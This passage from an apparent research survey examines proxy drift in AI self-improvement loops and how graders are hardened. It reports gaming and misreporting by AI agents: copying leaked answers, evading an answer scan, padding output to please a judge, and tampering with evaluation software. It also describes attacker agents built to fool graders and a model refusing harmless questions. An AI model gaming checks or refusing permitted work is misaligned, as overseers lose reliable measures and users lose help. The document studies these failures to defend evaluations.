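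METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference between passing the benchmark and being accepted by maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent approval would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

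After this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the benchmark's. They rejected some changes for poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported bug.

METR also asked whether the gap was growing, which would be a sign of proxy drift across the field. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The benchmark clearly overstated how useful the agents were, but there is only weak evidence that it also overstated their progress.

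The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better prompting or feedback would fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested was from 2025.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, which is a poor guide for work that needs the same task done correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people. In one question, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the questions within each group set nearly the same task with different details.

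Each model tried every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}.$$

One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 1/3. A group's score is the product of the scores on its four questions, so a model gets full marks only if it answers all four correctly every time.

The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries but averaged 86 percent on consistency. Small gaps between models on single tries also widened on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

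GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of its tries and answered 92.4 percent of the questions correctly all sixteen times. If its errors had been random, the second figure would have been only 70 percent, but they were concentrated in a few questions that it kept getting wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions they never got right and half from questions they sometimes got right. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73 percent of wrong answers.

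These figures do not measure how reliable the models are on ordinary questions, because Kelly's team kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed. Individual people also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, slightly below the single-try scores of the top 12 models. All four people who tried a question got it right only 63 percent of the time. Nobody measured whether a person would be consistent over sixteen tries.

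Reliability can improve along with accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.7 percent on single tries and 49.7 percent on consistency, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 93.4 percent and 73.7 percent. The single-try score understated the improvement in reliability between these two models.

### How much of the progress was real

Most of the progress on the older benchmarks was real. A decade of selection on ImageNet produced better image classifiers, and Kaggle contestants who rose on the public leaderboard usually rose on the private one too. Such gains generally carried over to new data, contrary to a prediction based on worst-case theory. The scores were much less reliable as measures of how good a model was. Choosing slightly different photographs changed ImageNet accuracy by 14 points, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed SWE-bench's tests.

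Progress in language models is harder to judge because several errors affect the same benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, memorized fixes raise scores, faulty tests lower them, and lenient tests let poor code pass. Researchers have not measured all three errors on the same models, so nobody can correct for them to find the true rate of progress. The rise in SWE-bench scores is still good evidence that coding agents improved, since METR's maintainers also accepted more of the newer models' work. But a gain of a few points near the top of such a benchmark is very little evidence of further improvement.

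An automated loop may not have the same luck. The older tests mostly had thousands of examples, and the people tuning models to them usually saw only a score. Many loops select on a few dozen tasks, and their proposers read the details of each failure and can build those details directly into the next version. Such a loop can overfit its test in days, and it lacks the check of other research groups trying to build on its results and finding that they don't work.

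## Protecting and renewing the score

Engineers have tried four ways to keep a score accurate while a loop runs. They can put the grader and the answers out of the system's reach, inspect high scorers before building on them, patch flaws in the grader, or replace the grader as the agents improve. All four mainly address exploits. Scores inflated by luck need other remedies, such as more selection tasks or an audit on new tasks.

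### Putting the grader and the answers out of reach

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models could improve the harness of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of the nine started from the same bare harness and could score up to 20 revisions on 160 selection tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then attempted 448 held-out tasks with each final harness.

The model rewriting the harness could read almost everything about the selection tasks, including the expected answers, because it had to work out why attempts failed. It could write only to the harness and a scratch folder. To score a revision, the software ran a read-only copy of the harness in a fresh workspace that held the task but no answers. The grading code, the task lists and the count of revisions stayed on a host system that the models could not edit. The held-out tasks ran only after the harness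 was final, and their results never went back to the model.

Some tasks required web searches, so the researchers could not block web access, even though benchmark answers sometimes appear online. Software scanned retrieved pages for known answers and gave a zero to any attempt that had received one. One model, MiniMax M3, evaded the scan. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which audited the full logs of every run, detected the evasion, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero.

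With these controls, all nine models gained 6.2 to 16.6 points on the held-out tasks. The controls did not remove luck or overfitting, however. Three of the final harnesses scored 45.4, 42.6 and 45.9 on the selection tasks but 39.4, 39.1 and 38.7 on the held-out tasks, which is 3.5 to 7.2 points lower. Part of that gap may have been there from the start, since the two sets contain different tasks. Keeping the sets separate also meant that nearly three quarters of the benchmark's tasks could not be used to improve the harness.

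In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running loops that rewrote prompts for legal document review and code assessment. In early runs, which lacked such barriers, agents found saved results from previous tests in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but the pass rate was 68.1 percent in a clean workspace without tools.

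The agents were caught because they passed a faulty test case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now puts one impossible case in each test set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This takes almost no effort and can reveal leaks that nobody has thought of, but an agent that recognized the impossible case could fail it on purpose.

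### Inspecting high scorers

A program can exploit a grader even if it cannot tamper with it. Vesper, the system that packed circles into a square, therefore has a second agent read each program after the grader has scored it. If this reviewer decides that a program exploits the evaluation, the program cannot become a parent, which keeps the trick from spreading. The review does not catch programs that scored well by luck, because they contain nothing suspicious.

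Ishibashi and colleagues gave every configuration the same budget of 40 million tokens, including those used by the reviewer. With the larger model, screening reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. They conclude that screening helped this model, but once they discarded impossible scores (anything above 3), the unscreened runs had found packings at least as good as those from the screened runs. The smaller model produced no detected exploits, and its screened runs finished slightly lower, at 2.612 and 2.627 compared with 2.636 for both unscreened configurations. With two runs per configuration, these differences could be chance. Screening should be more useful when nobody knows the highest possible score, because a simple cutoff can't remove the exploits in those problems.

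The reviewer's assessments also have to be accurate. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge had noticed the error handling but praised it as defensive.

Wahi tried to correct a judge like this one by rewriting its instructions and comparing its scores with reference scores for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement (%) | Average error (five-point scale) |
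|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for server code that leaks memory | 46.3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interface code that leaks memory | 42.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasoning written before the score | 51.9 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 brought no progress. Round 6 kept the scoring rules and changed only the order of the judge's output, so that the judge could no longer pick a score first and then justify it. Exact matches rose only slightly, from 25 at the start to 28. Each round ran once, and human engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, while a model tuned to agree with them supplied the other reference scores. The study is therefore weak evidence that the round 6 change helped, though it does show that four reasonable rewrites had no obvious benefit.

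An optimizer can also exploit a judge's preferences. In another of Wahi's loops, the optimizer filled every explanation with terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Wahi treats the judge's opinion as advice and uses fixed rules and a measured test score to decide which changes to keep. Over about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The judge had read and approved six of the 13, but those six lowered the test score when run, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

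Reviewing a change can take far fewer tokens than testing it. In one of Wahi's runs, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while testing on 100 cases took about 45 million. In Vesper, the reviewer took a noticeable share of the budget because an ordinary program scores the packings without using any tokens.

### Finding and patching flaws in the grader

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to earn full marks on 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work. At least one model succeeded on 323 of them, or 16 percent. People usually patch flaws that allow such cheating one at a time, after someone has exploited them, so the researchers built a loop to find and fix them in advance.

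The loop uses three agents. An attacker, which can read the grader's code, tries to pass without solving the task. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the grader to reject what the attacker did. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver passes. The attacker keeps trying against the patched grader until it has no new approaches or no attempts left. Tasks that share grading code also share patches.

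All three agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, and the researchers tested the patched graders against stronger models. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell to zero, from 62 percent with published exploits and 76 percent without hints. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate without hints fell from 61 percent to zero.

The results on Terminal Bench were weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 50 to 39 percent with published exploits and from 39 to 17 percent without hints. The patched graders also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65 percent instead of 76. The KernelBench tasks all use one grader, so a patch found on any task protects the rest, while Terminal Bench tasks each check something different and share less grading code.

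The KernelBench results also show why the solver matters. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution on this benchmark. The fixer then blocked a standard way of submitting kernels that the reference did not use, and the final grader rejected every honest solution from the test models. After the fixer relaxed two of its defences, the grader accepted honest solutions as often as before, and the attacks still failed.

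The zeros on KernelBench are less conclusive than they look because Zhong and colleagues scored one fixed set of attacks on every version of the grader, so the attackers never got to respond to a patch. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested attackers on each version. It first moved the grader into a separate sandbox, which shows how much isolation achieves before any patching. The table gives the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

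| Type of attempt | Original | Grader isolated | Isolated and patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attack with published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Attack after reading the grader's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest attempt | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Isolation stopped most of the published exploits but barely slowed an attacker that could read the grader's code. Patching helped against all three kinds of attack, with diminishing returns. For attackers that had read the code, the first two rounds of patching cut the success rate from 96 to 77 percent, and the next 13 rounds lowered it only to 63 percent. On KernelBench, three strong models almost never fooled the patched graders without seeing the code, but succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of attempts when they could read it. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping the code secret.

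In this version, the loop also checked every patch by reviewing it, rerunning known honest solutions and having a solver start from scratch. Without these checks, the patched graders accepted only 71 percent of Opus 5's honest attempts.

These attackers were told to cheat, so their success rates show how easy a grader is to fool, not how often a self-improvement loop would fool it. Patching also fixes only the flaws the attacker finds, and some tasks can't be patched. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. A grader inside the test environment can't distinguish this from an ordinary deletion because both leave the same visible result.

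### Replacing the grader as the agents improve

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes the grader one of the things the loop improves. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and takes its name from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each program in its archive contains agents that do a task, such as writing papers, and evaluators that judge that kind of work. Another agent can rewrite both. The search runs in stretches called epochs.

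1. When an epoch begins, the system freezes one evaluator. This evaluator grades every task agent until the epoch ends, so all of them face the same standard.
2. During the epoch, the search also produces new evaluators. The system tests them on outside labels, such as human reviewers' decisions to accept or reject papers.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best record on those labels takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
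4. The system deletes every score that depended on the replaced evaluator, because scores from two evaluators are not comparable. It keeps the programs themselves, and grades an old one again only if the search returns to it.

The choice in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. For an evaluator with $S$ correct and $F$ incorrect judgments, the estimate is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution

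$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F).$$

An evaluator that is right 9 times out of 10 counts as about 64 percent accurate, and one that is right 90 times out of 100 counts as about 84 percent accurate, so an evaluator is rarely chosen because of a short lucky streak. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of an evaluator's true accuracy on the labels, a replacement evaluator can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate on them than the one it replaces.

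Regrading old programs costs money, so the epochs get longer as the search goes on. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, a search with 1,000 evaluations repeats at most 2,000. Repeating all earlier evaluations after every new one would take about 500,000 repeats.

The clearest benefit came in programming, where the search added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests that already existed. Its best agent passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0 percent for a search without the reviewer. The difference was smaller on Polyglot, at 71.7 versus 69.9 percent.

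Results are harder to interpret where no test exists. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 percent of the papers from the new system's writer, compared with 21.8 percent from a search of similar cost with a fixed reviewer. One of the reviewers came from the new system, but the gap is similar without it, at 42.0 to 25.7 percent. No human reviewers read the papers, so the writer may have become better at writing research papers or only at getting them past AI reviewers. For olympiad proofs, the best new agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and an existing system built by people averaged 4.07. Without the new system's own grader, the new agent averaged 4.03 and the existing system 4.08.

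Outside labels can also miss the cases that matter. A reviewer that the baseline search had tuned on human-written papers accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of each kind, although half of the human-written papers had actually been accepted. The correction assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

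Choosing evaluators by outside labels matters because two parts that adapt only to each other can come to depend on each other's quirks. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this in agents whose model trains alongside a collection of written instructions, called skills. The training methods generally keep a new skill if it helps the current model. After training, the researchers had another model reword the skills, remove steps or make them misleading.

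The worst of these changes lowered the success rate by 4.9 to 12.6 percentage points across six combinations of method and benchmark, erasing 52 to 93 percent of the gain from the skills. In one combination, the agent succeeded 63.3 percent of the time without skills, 76.9 percent with them, and 64.3 percent after they were reworded without changing their meaning. Sensitivity to such changes grew during training in five of the six combinations, and Feng and colleagues propose no fix.

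The damage came from changing the skills afterwards, and the skills are not graders, so this is not proxy drift. But an evaluator chosen because the current agents do well under it could develop the same dependence. The Red Queen system avoids this when it promotes evaluators because it ignores the task agents' scores. Within an epoch, though, the agents can still adapt to the quirks of the evaluator grading them.

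### Information from outside the loop

Every remedy here relies on something the loop did not produce, whether held-out tasks, honest solutions or human decisions. In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) note that all earlier systems with improving evaluators check those evaluators against an external benchmark, a formal proof checker or human judgment. They use their own system to test how far a loop can get when it writes its own graders.

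VeriEvolve wrote graders for 30 file-handling tasks from the task instructions alone. On 122 results that agents later produced, these graders gave the same verdict as expert-written graders 113 times. A search guided by VeriEvolve's graders raised the number of tasks a weaker model solved from 6 to 18, according to the expert-written graders. VeriEvolve's graders counted 21 because they passed three failures.

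Once those three errors were known, fixing the graders took about 64,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the tokens spent in that stage of the work. But finding the errors required the expert-written graders. Li and colleagues checked whether the system could have found them without those graders by flagging any accepted result that differed from a stronger model's. This would have caught all three failures, but it would also have flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

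Outside information is easy to get where a computer can produce it on demand. A proof checker can verify any number of proofs, the rules of Go can determine the winner of any number of games, and the occasional longer tests that Moser and colleagues suggest require only computing time. Someone still has to choose the right measurement, and the speed of a kernel running alone turned out to be the wrong one.

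Reliable labels are scarce where the answer depends on expert judgment. The experts who built VeriEvolve's benchmark spent several hours on each task and its grader. Wahi had human scores for 15 code directories and used a model to label the rest because there would otherwise have been no benchmark. Past decisions, such as conference reviews, are easier to collect, but they cover only the kinds of work that people have already judged. Labels also become less useful with reuse, so a long run needs a steady supply of new ones.

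## Does proxy drift cap self-improvement or only slow it?

If a loop's labels become less useful as it runs, its progress depends on how quickly new ones arrive. Some researchers think self-improvement must eventually stall for this reason, while others expect it to continue but require more resources.

### The argument for a ceiling

The case for a ceiling rests on four premises:

1. The loop can see its proxy score but not true performance.
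2. The gap between them grows as the loop optimizes the score.
3. Closing the gap takes information from outside the loop.
4. This information does not get cheaper as the system improves.

These premises alone imply only a slower loop, because a loop that needs the same resources for every repair can keep making repairs. Self-improvement hits a ceiling only if the resources needed per repair grow faster than the system's ability to supply them, or if repairs stop working.

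*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every score is a proxy and that optimization widens the gap between the proxy and the intended goal, so no fixed reward function stays effective as a model becomes more capable. However, it does not argue for a ceiling on improvement, because the team recommends rebuilding the checks as the model improves and reports gains from doing so. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* does argue for a ceiling, but only for models that grade their own work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, describing a consensus that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Its main examples are models that revise their own text or train on earlier models' output, where outside information is scarce.

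In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI systems able to automate AI research could improve software at an accelerating rate, even without more computer chips. Their argument depends on how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, and proxy drift would reduce that progress.

### Which shortcuts pay

The Qwen team calls reward hacking inevitable, citing Skalse and colleagues as well as Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly judge every other program's behaviour. These are worst-case results, as is the harmful chain of updates that Moser and colleagues constructed, so they do not show that a particular loop's gap must keep growing. In practice, the gap on kernel tasks more than doubled during one set of searches, while hacking fell during Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² run.

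Whether proxy drift caps self-improvement or only slows it may depend largely on which shortcuts raise the score. The Qwen team reviewed one of its models' behaviour on programming tasks after engineers had removed some obvious leaks, such as later versions of the code. The table compares the pass rate for all attempts with the pass rate for those that involved a suspicious behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) |
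|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3 | 41.5 |

Training on these pass rates would probably encourage the model to retrieve solutions and discourage tampering. But the correlations are weak. The model may also have tampered mostly on tasks it could not solve, so tampering may not have lowered the pass rate.

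The team then added a judge to filter out badly specified tasks and a monitor for shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of hacked solutions fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If both are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 percent while real performance rose by half. A gate based only on the total pass rate would have kept the worse model. The result shows that a repair can restore real progress, although any hack the researchers missed would count as a clean solution.

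### What has to come from outside

A loop can run without people and still receive outside information. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish autonomy from isolation. An automated scientist that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checks might need little human labour, but its results could still prove it wrong. A loop becomes isolated when one family of models supplies the proposals, targets and judgements. A rising score may then mean only that the models agree more.

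Zenil and colleagues point out that the share of outside data can shrink toward zero and still correct an error completely. Suppose each round $s$ of training gives outside data a weight of $\alpha_s$. The fraction of the original error left after $t$ rounds is

$$\beta_t = \prod_{s<t}(1-\alpha_s).$$

If the share of outside data in each round is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 99 rounds remove 99 percent of the error, using outside data equal to about 4.2 full rounds. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the error always remains. The outside share can therefore fall, but not too quickly. This calculation covers only an error present at the start, measured against a fixed source of correct data. It leaves out errors that later rounds add. A system meant to surpass its reference data also needs some other standard.

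Jain tested how well models judge their own answers on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then picked one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7 percent of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9 percent. Self-grading achieved only 36 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

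A stronger judge from another model family raised the result by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). Jain also found a larger gap for the better of two problem-solving models and concluded that the gap widens with ability, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Running code is one easy way to get outside information. *ReVeal* trained a model to write tests for its own programs and use the results to revise them. The model kept improving its programs for more than 20 turns, although its training had covered only three. The test results are real evidence about the program, but the model still chooses what to test. If it misunderstands the task, it may write a wrong program and tests that the program passes.

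### The price of checking better systems

The fewer mistakes a system makes, the more labels it can take to measure them. *The Verification Tax* (2026) analyses tests of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For a model with error rate $\varepsilon$, its condition for a meaningful test with a fixed stock of $M$ labels amounts to

$$M > \frac{L}{\varepsilon^2},$$

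where $L$ is a constant that the paper sets to 1 in its main example. An error rate of 1 percent then calls for 10,000 labels, and an error rate of 0.1 percent for a million. If testers can choose which cases to label as they go, the requirement falls to about $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 and 1,000 labels. According to the paper, no current evaluation framework supports this at scale.

Engineers can switch to harder tasks, where errors are common again and fewer labels are enough. But experts usually take longer to label harder tasks, so each label costs more.

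Better systems can also be better graders, which lessens the effect of proxy drift. The Qwen team had four models judge AI-written code repositories. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly chose the best of several versions 70.4 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 54.5 percent of the time. The team also used an automated judge to select training examples for a smaller model, which then scored 23.5 on a repository-building test. Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples gave 21.6, so the judge's selection helped, but training on about twice as many unfiltered examples gave 24.8.

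In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get more use out of existing solutions, which still come from outside the self-improvement loop. Showing a model the correct solution to a problem makes it a better judge of other attempts. They then train a verifier to make similar judgements without seeing the solution. Training a problem-solving model with this verifier improved its performance even when it later worked alone.

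As a system becomes more capable, more labels may be needed to detect its rare errors, but better graders and tools reduce the share of the work that people must do. These studies do not measure both effects on the same system, so they cannot show which is larger.

### An illustrative model

Consider an imaginary loop that adds 2 points to its proxy score every round. At first, 90 percent of the gain is real, but this share shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 10 percent, each round. Counting rounds from zero, the real gain in round $t$ is $1.8e^{-0.1t}$. If nobody renews the score, the total real gain approaches

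$$\frac{1.8}{1-e^{-0.1}} \approx 18.9 \text{ points}.$$

Now suppose engineers fully renew the score after every ten rounds, so that 90 percent of the gain is real again. Each block of ten rounds adds

$$1.8\,\frac{1-e^{-1}}{1-e^{-0.1}} \approx 12.0 \text{ points}.$$

| Rounds | Total proxy gain | Real gain without renewal | Real gain with renewal every ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
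| 20 | 40 | 16.4 | 23.9 |
| 30 | 60 | 18.0 | 35.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 18.8 | 59.8 |

Without any decay, ten rounds would add 18 real points. Drift therefore reduces the renewed loop's progress by a third but does not cap it. Renewing every five rounds would yield 14.9 points per ten rounds and cut the loss to about 17 percent, but it would require twice as many renewals.

All these numbers are invented, and the experiments described so far do not supply a decay rate to use instead. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) proposed the decaying-alignment model described earlier but did not specify its decay rate. The illustration is too optimistic in one respect, because its real gains shrink but never turn into losses, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues they did. It also assumes that the proposer can always find more improvements. A real loop could level off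 because the easy improvements are gone, even if its score measured real performance perfectly.

### When the cost becomes a ceiling

Renewals might work less well each time, and whether the total gain then has a ceiling depends on how fast their benefit shrinks. If every renewal restores only 80 percent of the real share that the previous one restored, successive blocks add 12.0, 9.6, 7.7 points and so on, and the total approaches about 60. If the blocks instead shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, the total grows without limit, though ever more slowly.

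Renewals might also remain fully effective but cost more as the system improves. Suppose each one costs 50 percent more than the last. A budget of 100 times the first renewal's price buys nine renewals, for a total real gain of about 120 points. A budget ten times as large buys 15 renewals, for a total of about 191 points. The loop could always go further with more money, but a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to stop.

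The outcome changes if the system's own improvement makes renewals easier. If the system became 50 percent more productive at building and running checks from one renewal to the next, that would fully offset the increase in effort each renewal takes. A better programmer can plausibly write better tests, but programming skill may help less with labels that require months of observation or the judgement of a few specialists.

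According to Eth and Davidson, a loop accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Wasting a constant third of the effort would slow the loop but still let it accelerate, while a growing loss could prevent acceleration. Suppose each doubling of cumulative effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, and research effort otherwise grows in step with efficiency. If drift reduced the useful share of research by more than about 11 percent with every doubling of efficiency, the doublings would come more and more slowly. Progress would never stop in this model, but it would not produce an explosion.

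### Where the check nearly equals the goal

Machine-checked proof is the clearest exception to the argument for a ceiling. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (The New York Times, 2026, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*). The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

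A wrong proof can get past Lean only if the checker has a bug or the formal statement differs from the claim people have in mind. Lean also applies the same standard to the ten-thousandth proof as to the first. For proof correctness, then, the gap between the score and the goal need not grow, and outside correction takes little more than computing time.

Choosing which theorem to prove is a separate problem. Lean will accept proofs of countless uninteresting statements, so a loop that counted proved theorems could raise its score without contributing anything to mathematics. The Exponential Time Hypothesis mattered because many other results depended on it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) explains that those results have now lost that support. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm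 for a separate refutation with no human input, but the hypothesis was already a well-known target.

Lean does not check whether a proof is easy to understand, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The theorem also does not show that the new algorithm is useful in practice, since it concerns how running time grows as problems become very large.

Software verification has a similar strength and limit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model with a program verifier, which checks by proof that code meets its specification. The model's success rate on held-out tasks from the DafnyBench benchmark rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. It also improved on three sets of verification problems it had not trained on, one of them in a proof language it had never seen. Even so, the researchers added an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier. A proof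 of correctness shows little if the specification is too weak or an agent has changed it to suit the code.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are most reliable. They rank the checks from formal verifiers down to a model's own opinion of its work. The ranking doesn't cover choosing what is worth evaluating. The pattern comes from an overall reading of the literature, not a controlled comparison, so it may arise because developers put more effort into loops where checking is easy.

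### Evidence from inside a laboratory

OpenAI has published two records of progress from a period when its agents took on more of its research. One, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), tracks pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

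Luck and tampering are unlikely to explain a long, steep fall in loss on unseen text, so the record is good evidence that OpenAI's training methods kept improving, and evidence against any ceiling predicted to take hold by 2026. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement loops, because it does not separate the agents' contribution from additional computing power or people's ideas. Predicting code is also only a proxy for useful work. If the test includes recent code that AI models wrote, the code itself may have become easier to predict.

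The other record covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026), agents working unaided in October completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Completing these tasks is closer to real research than scoring well on a benchmark, but researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the mix may have changed. Someone also has to decide whether a task is complete, and a completed task may not improve the next model.

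Neither record settles whether there is a ceiling. In the illustrative model, the loop without renewal gains 7.4 real points in its first five rounds, compared with 9 for a loop without drift, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data from such a short period. Laboratories also keep replacing their tests, as OpenAI did when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, so continued progress would not show that a loop could keep improving without renewal. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes reporting two numbers with every self-improvement result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported. A falling loss shows progress but not how much outside information it took.

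### Strong only where scores exist

Drift could also leave a system excellent at what its loop can measure but mediocre at everything else. *MetaRSI / RSI2* states as a law that self-improvement can enter only domains where people can check the results, and that capability determines only whether entering is worthwhile. The proposed reason is that engineers build loops where checking takes few resources. On this view, people would extend self-improvement to more domains by building more verifiers.

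Skills that the loop does not measure can still improve. The AIDE² agents got better at weather modelling, and the model trained with a program verifier got better at proofs in an unfamiliar language. In a translation study that Chen, Wang and Qu describe, which covered nine language models and seven language pairs, asking a model to refine its translations mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original meaning improved less, and less consistently. Unmeasured qualities can also get worse, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for systems that must divide fixed resources between measured and unmeasured goals.

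OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Ease of measurement probably doesn't explain this difference, because engineers can test the speed and output of serving code fairly directly.

A system's weakness at something the loop needs, such as choosing research questions or noticing that a test has stopped working, limits the loop. Suppose a loop can measure and speed up the work that takes nine tenths of research time, but not the rest. Making the measurable part 100 times faster speeds up research overall by a factor of about 9, and speeding it up further can't raise that factor above 10. This limit applies even if the proxy score is perfectly accurate for the work it covers. The loop could get around it only by learning to do the remaining tenth or by replacing some of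 it with measurable work, such as running a hundred quick experiments instead of relying on a researcher's judgement to choose one.
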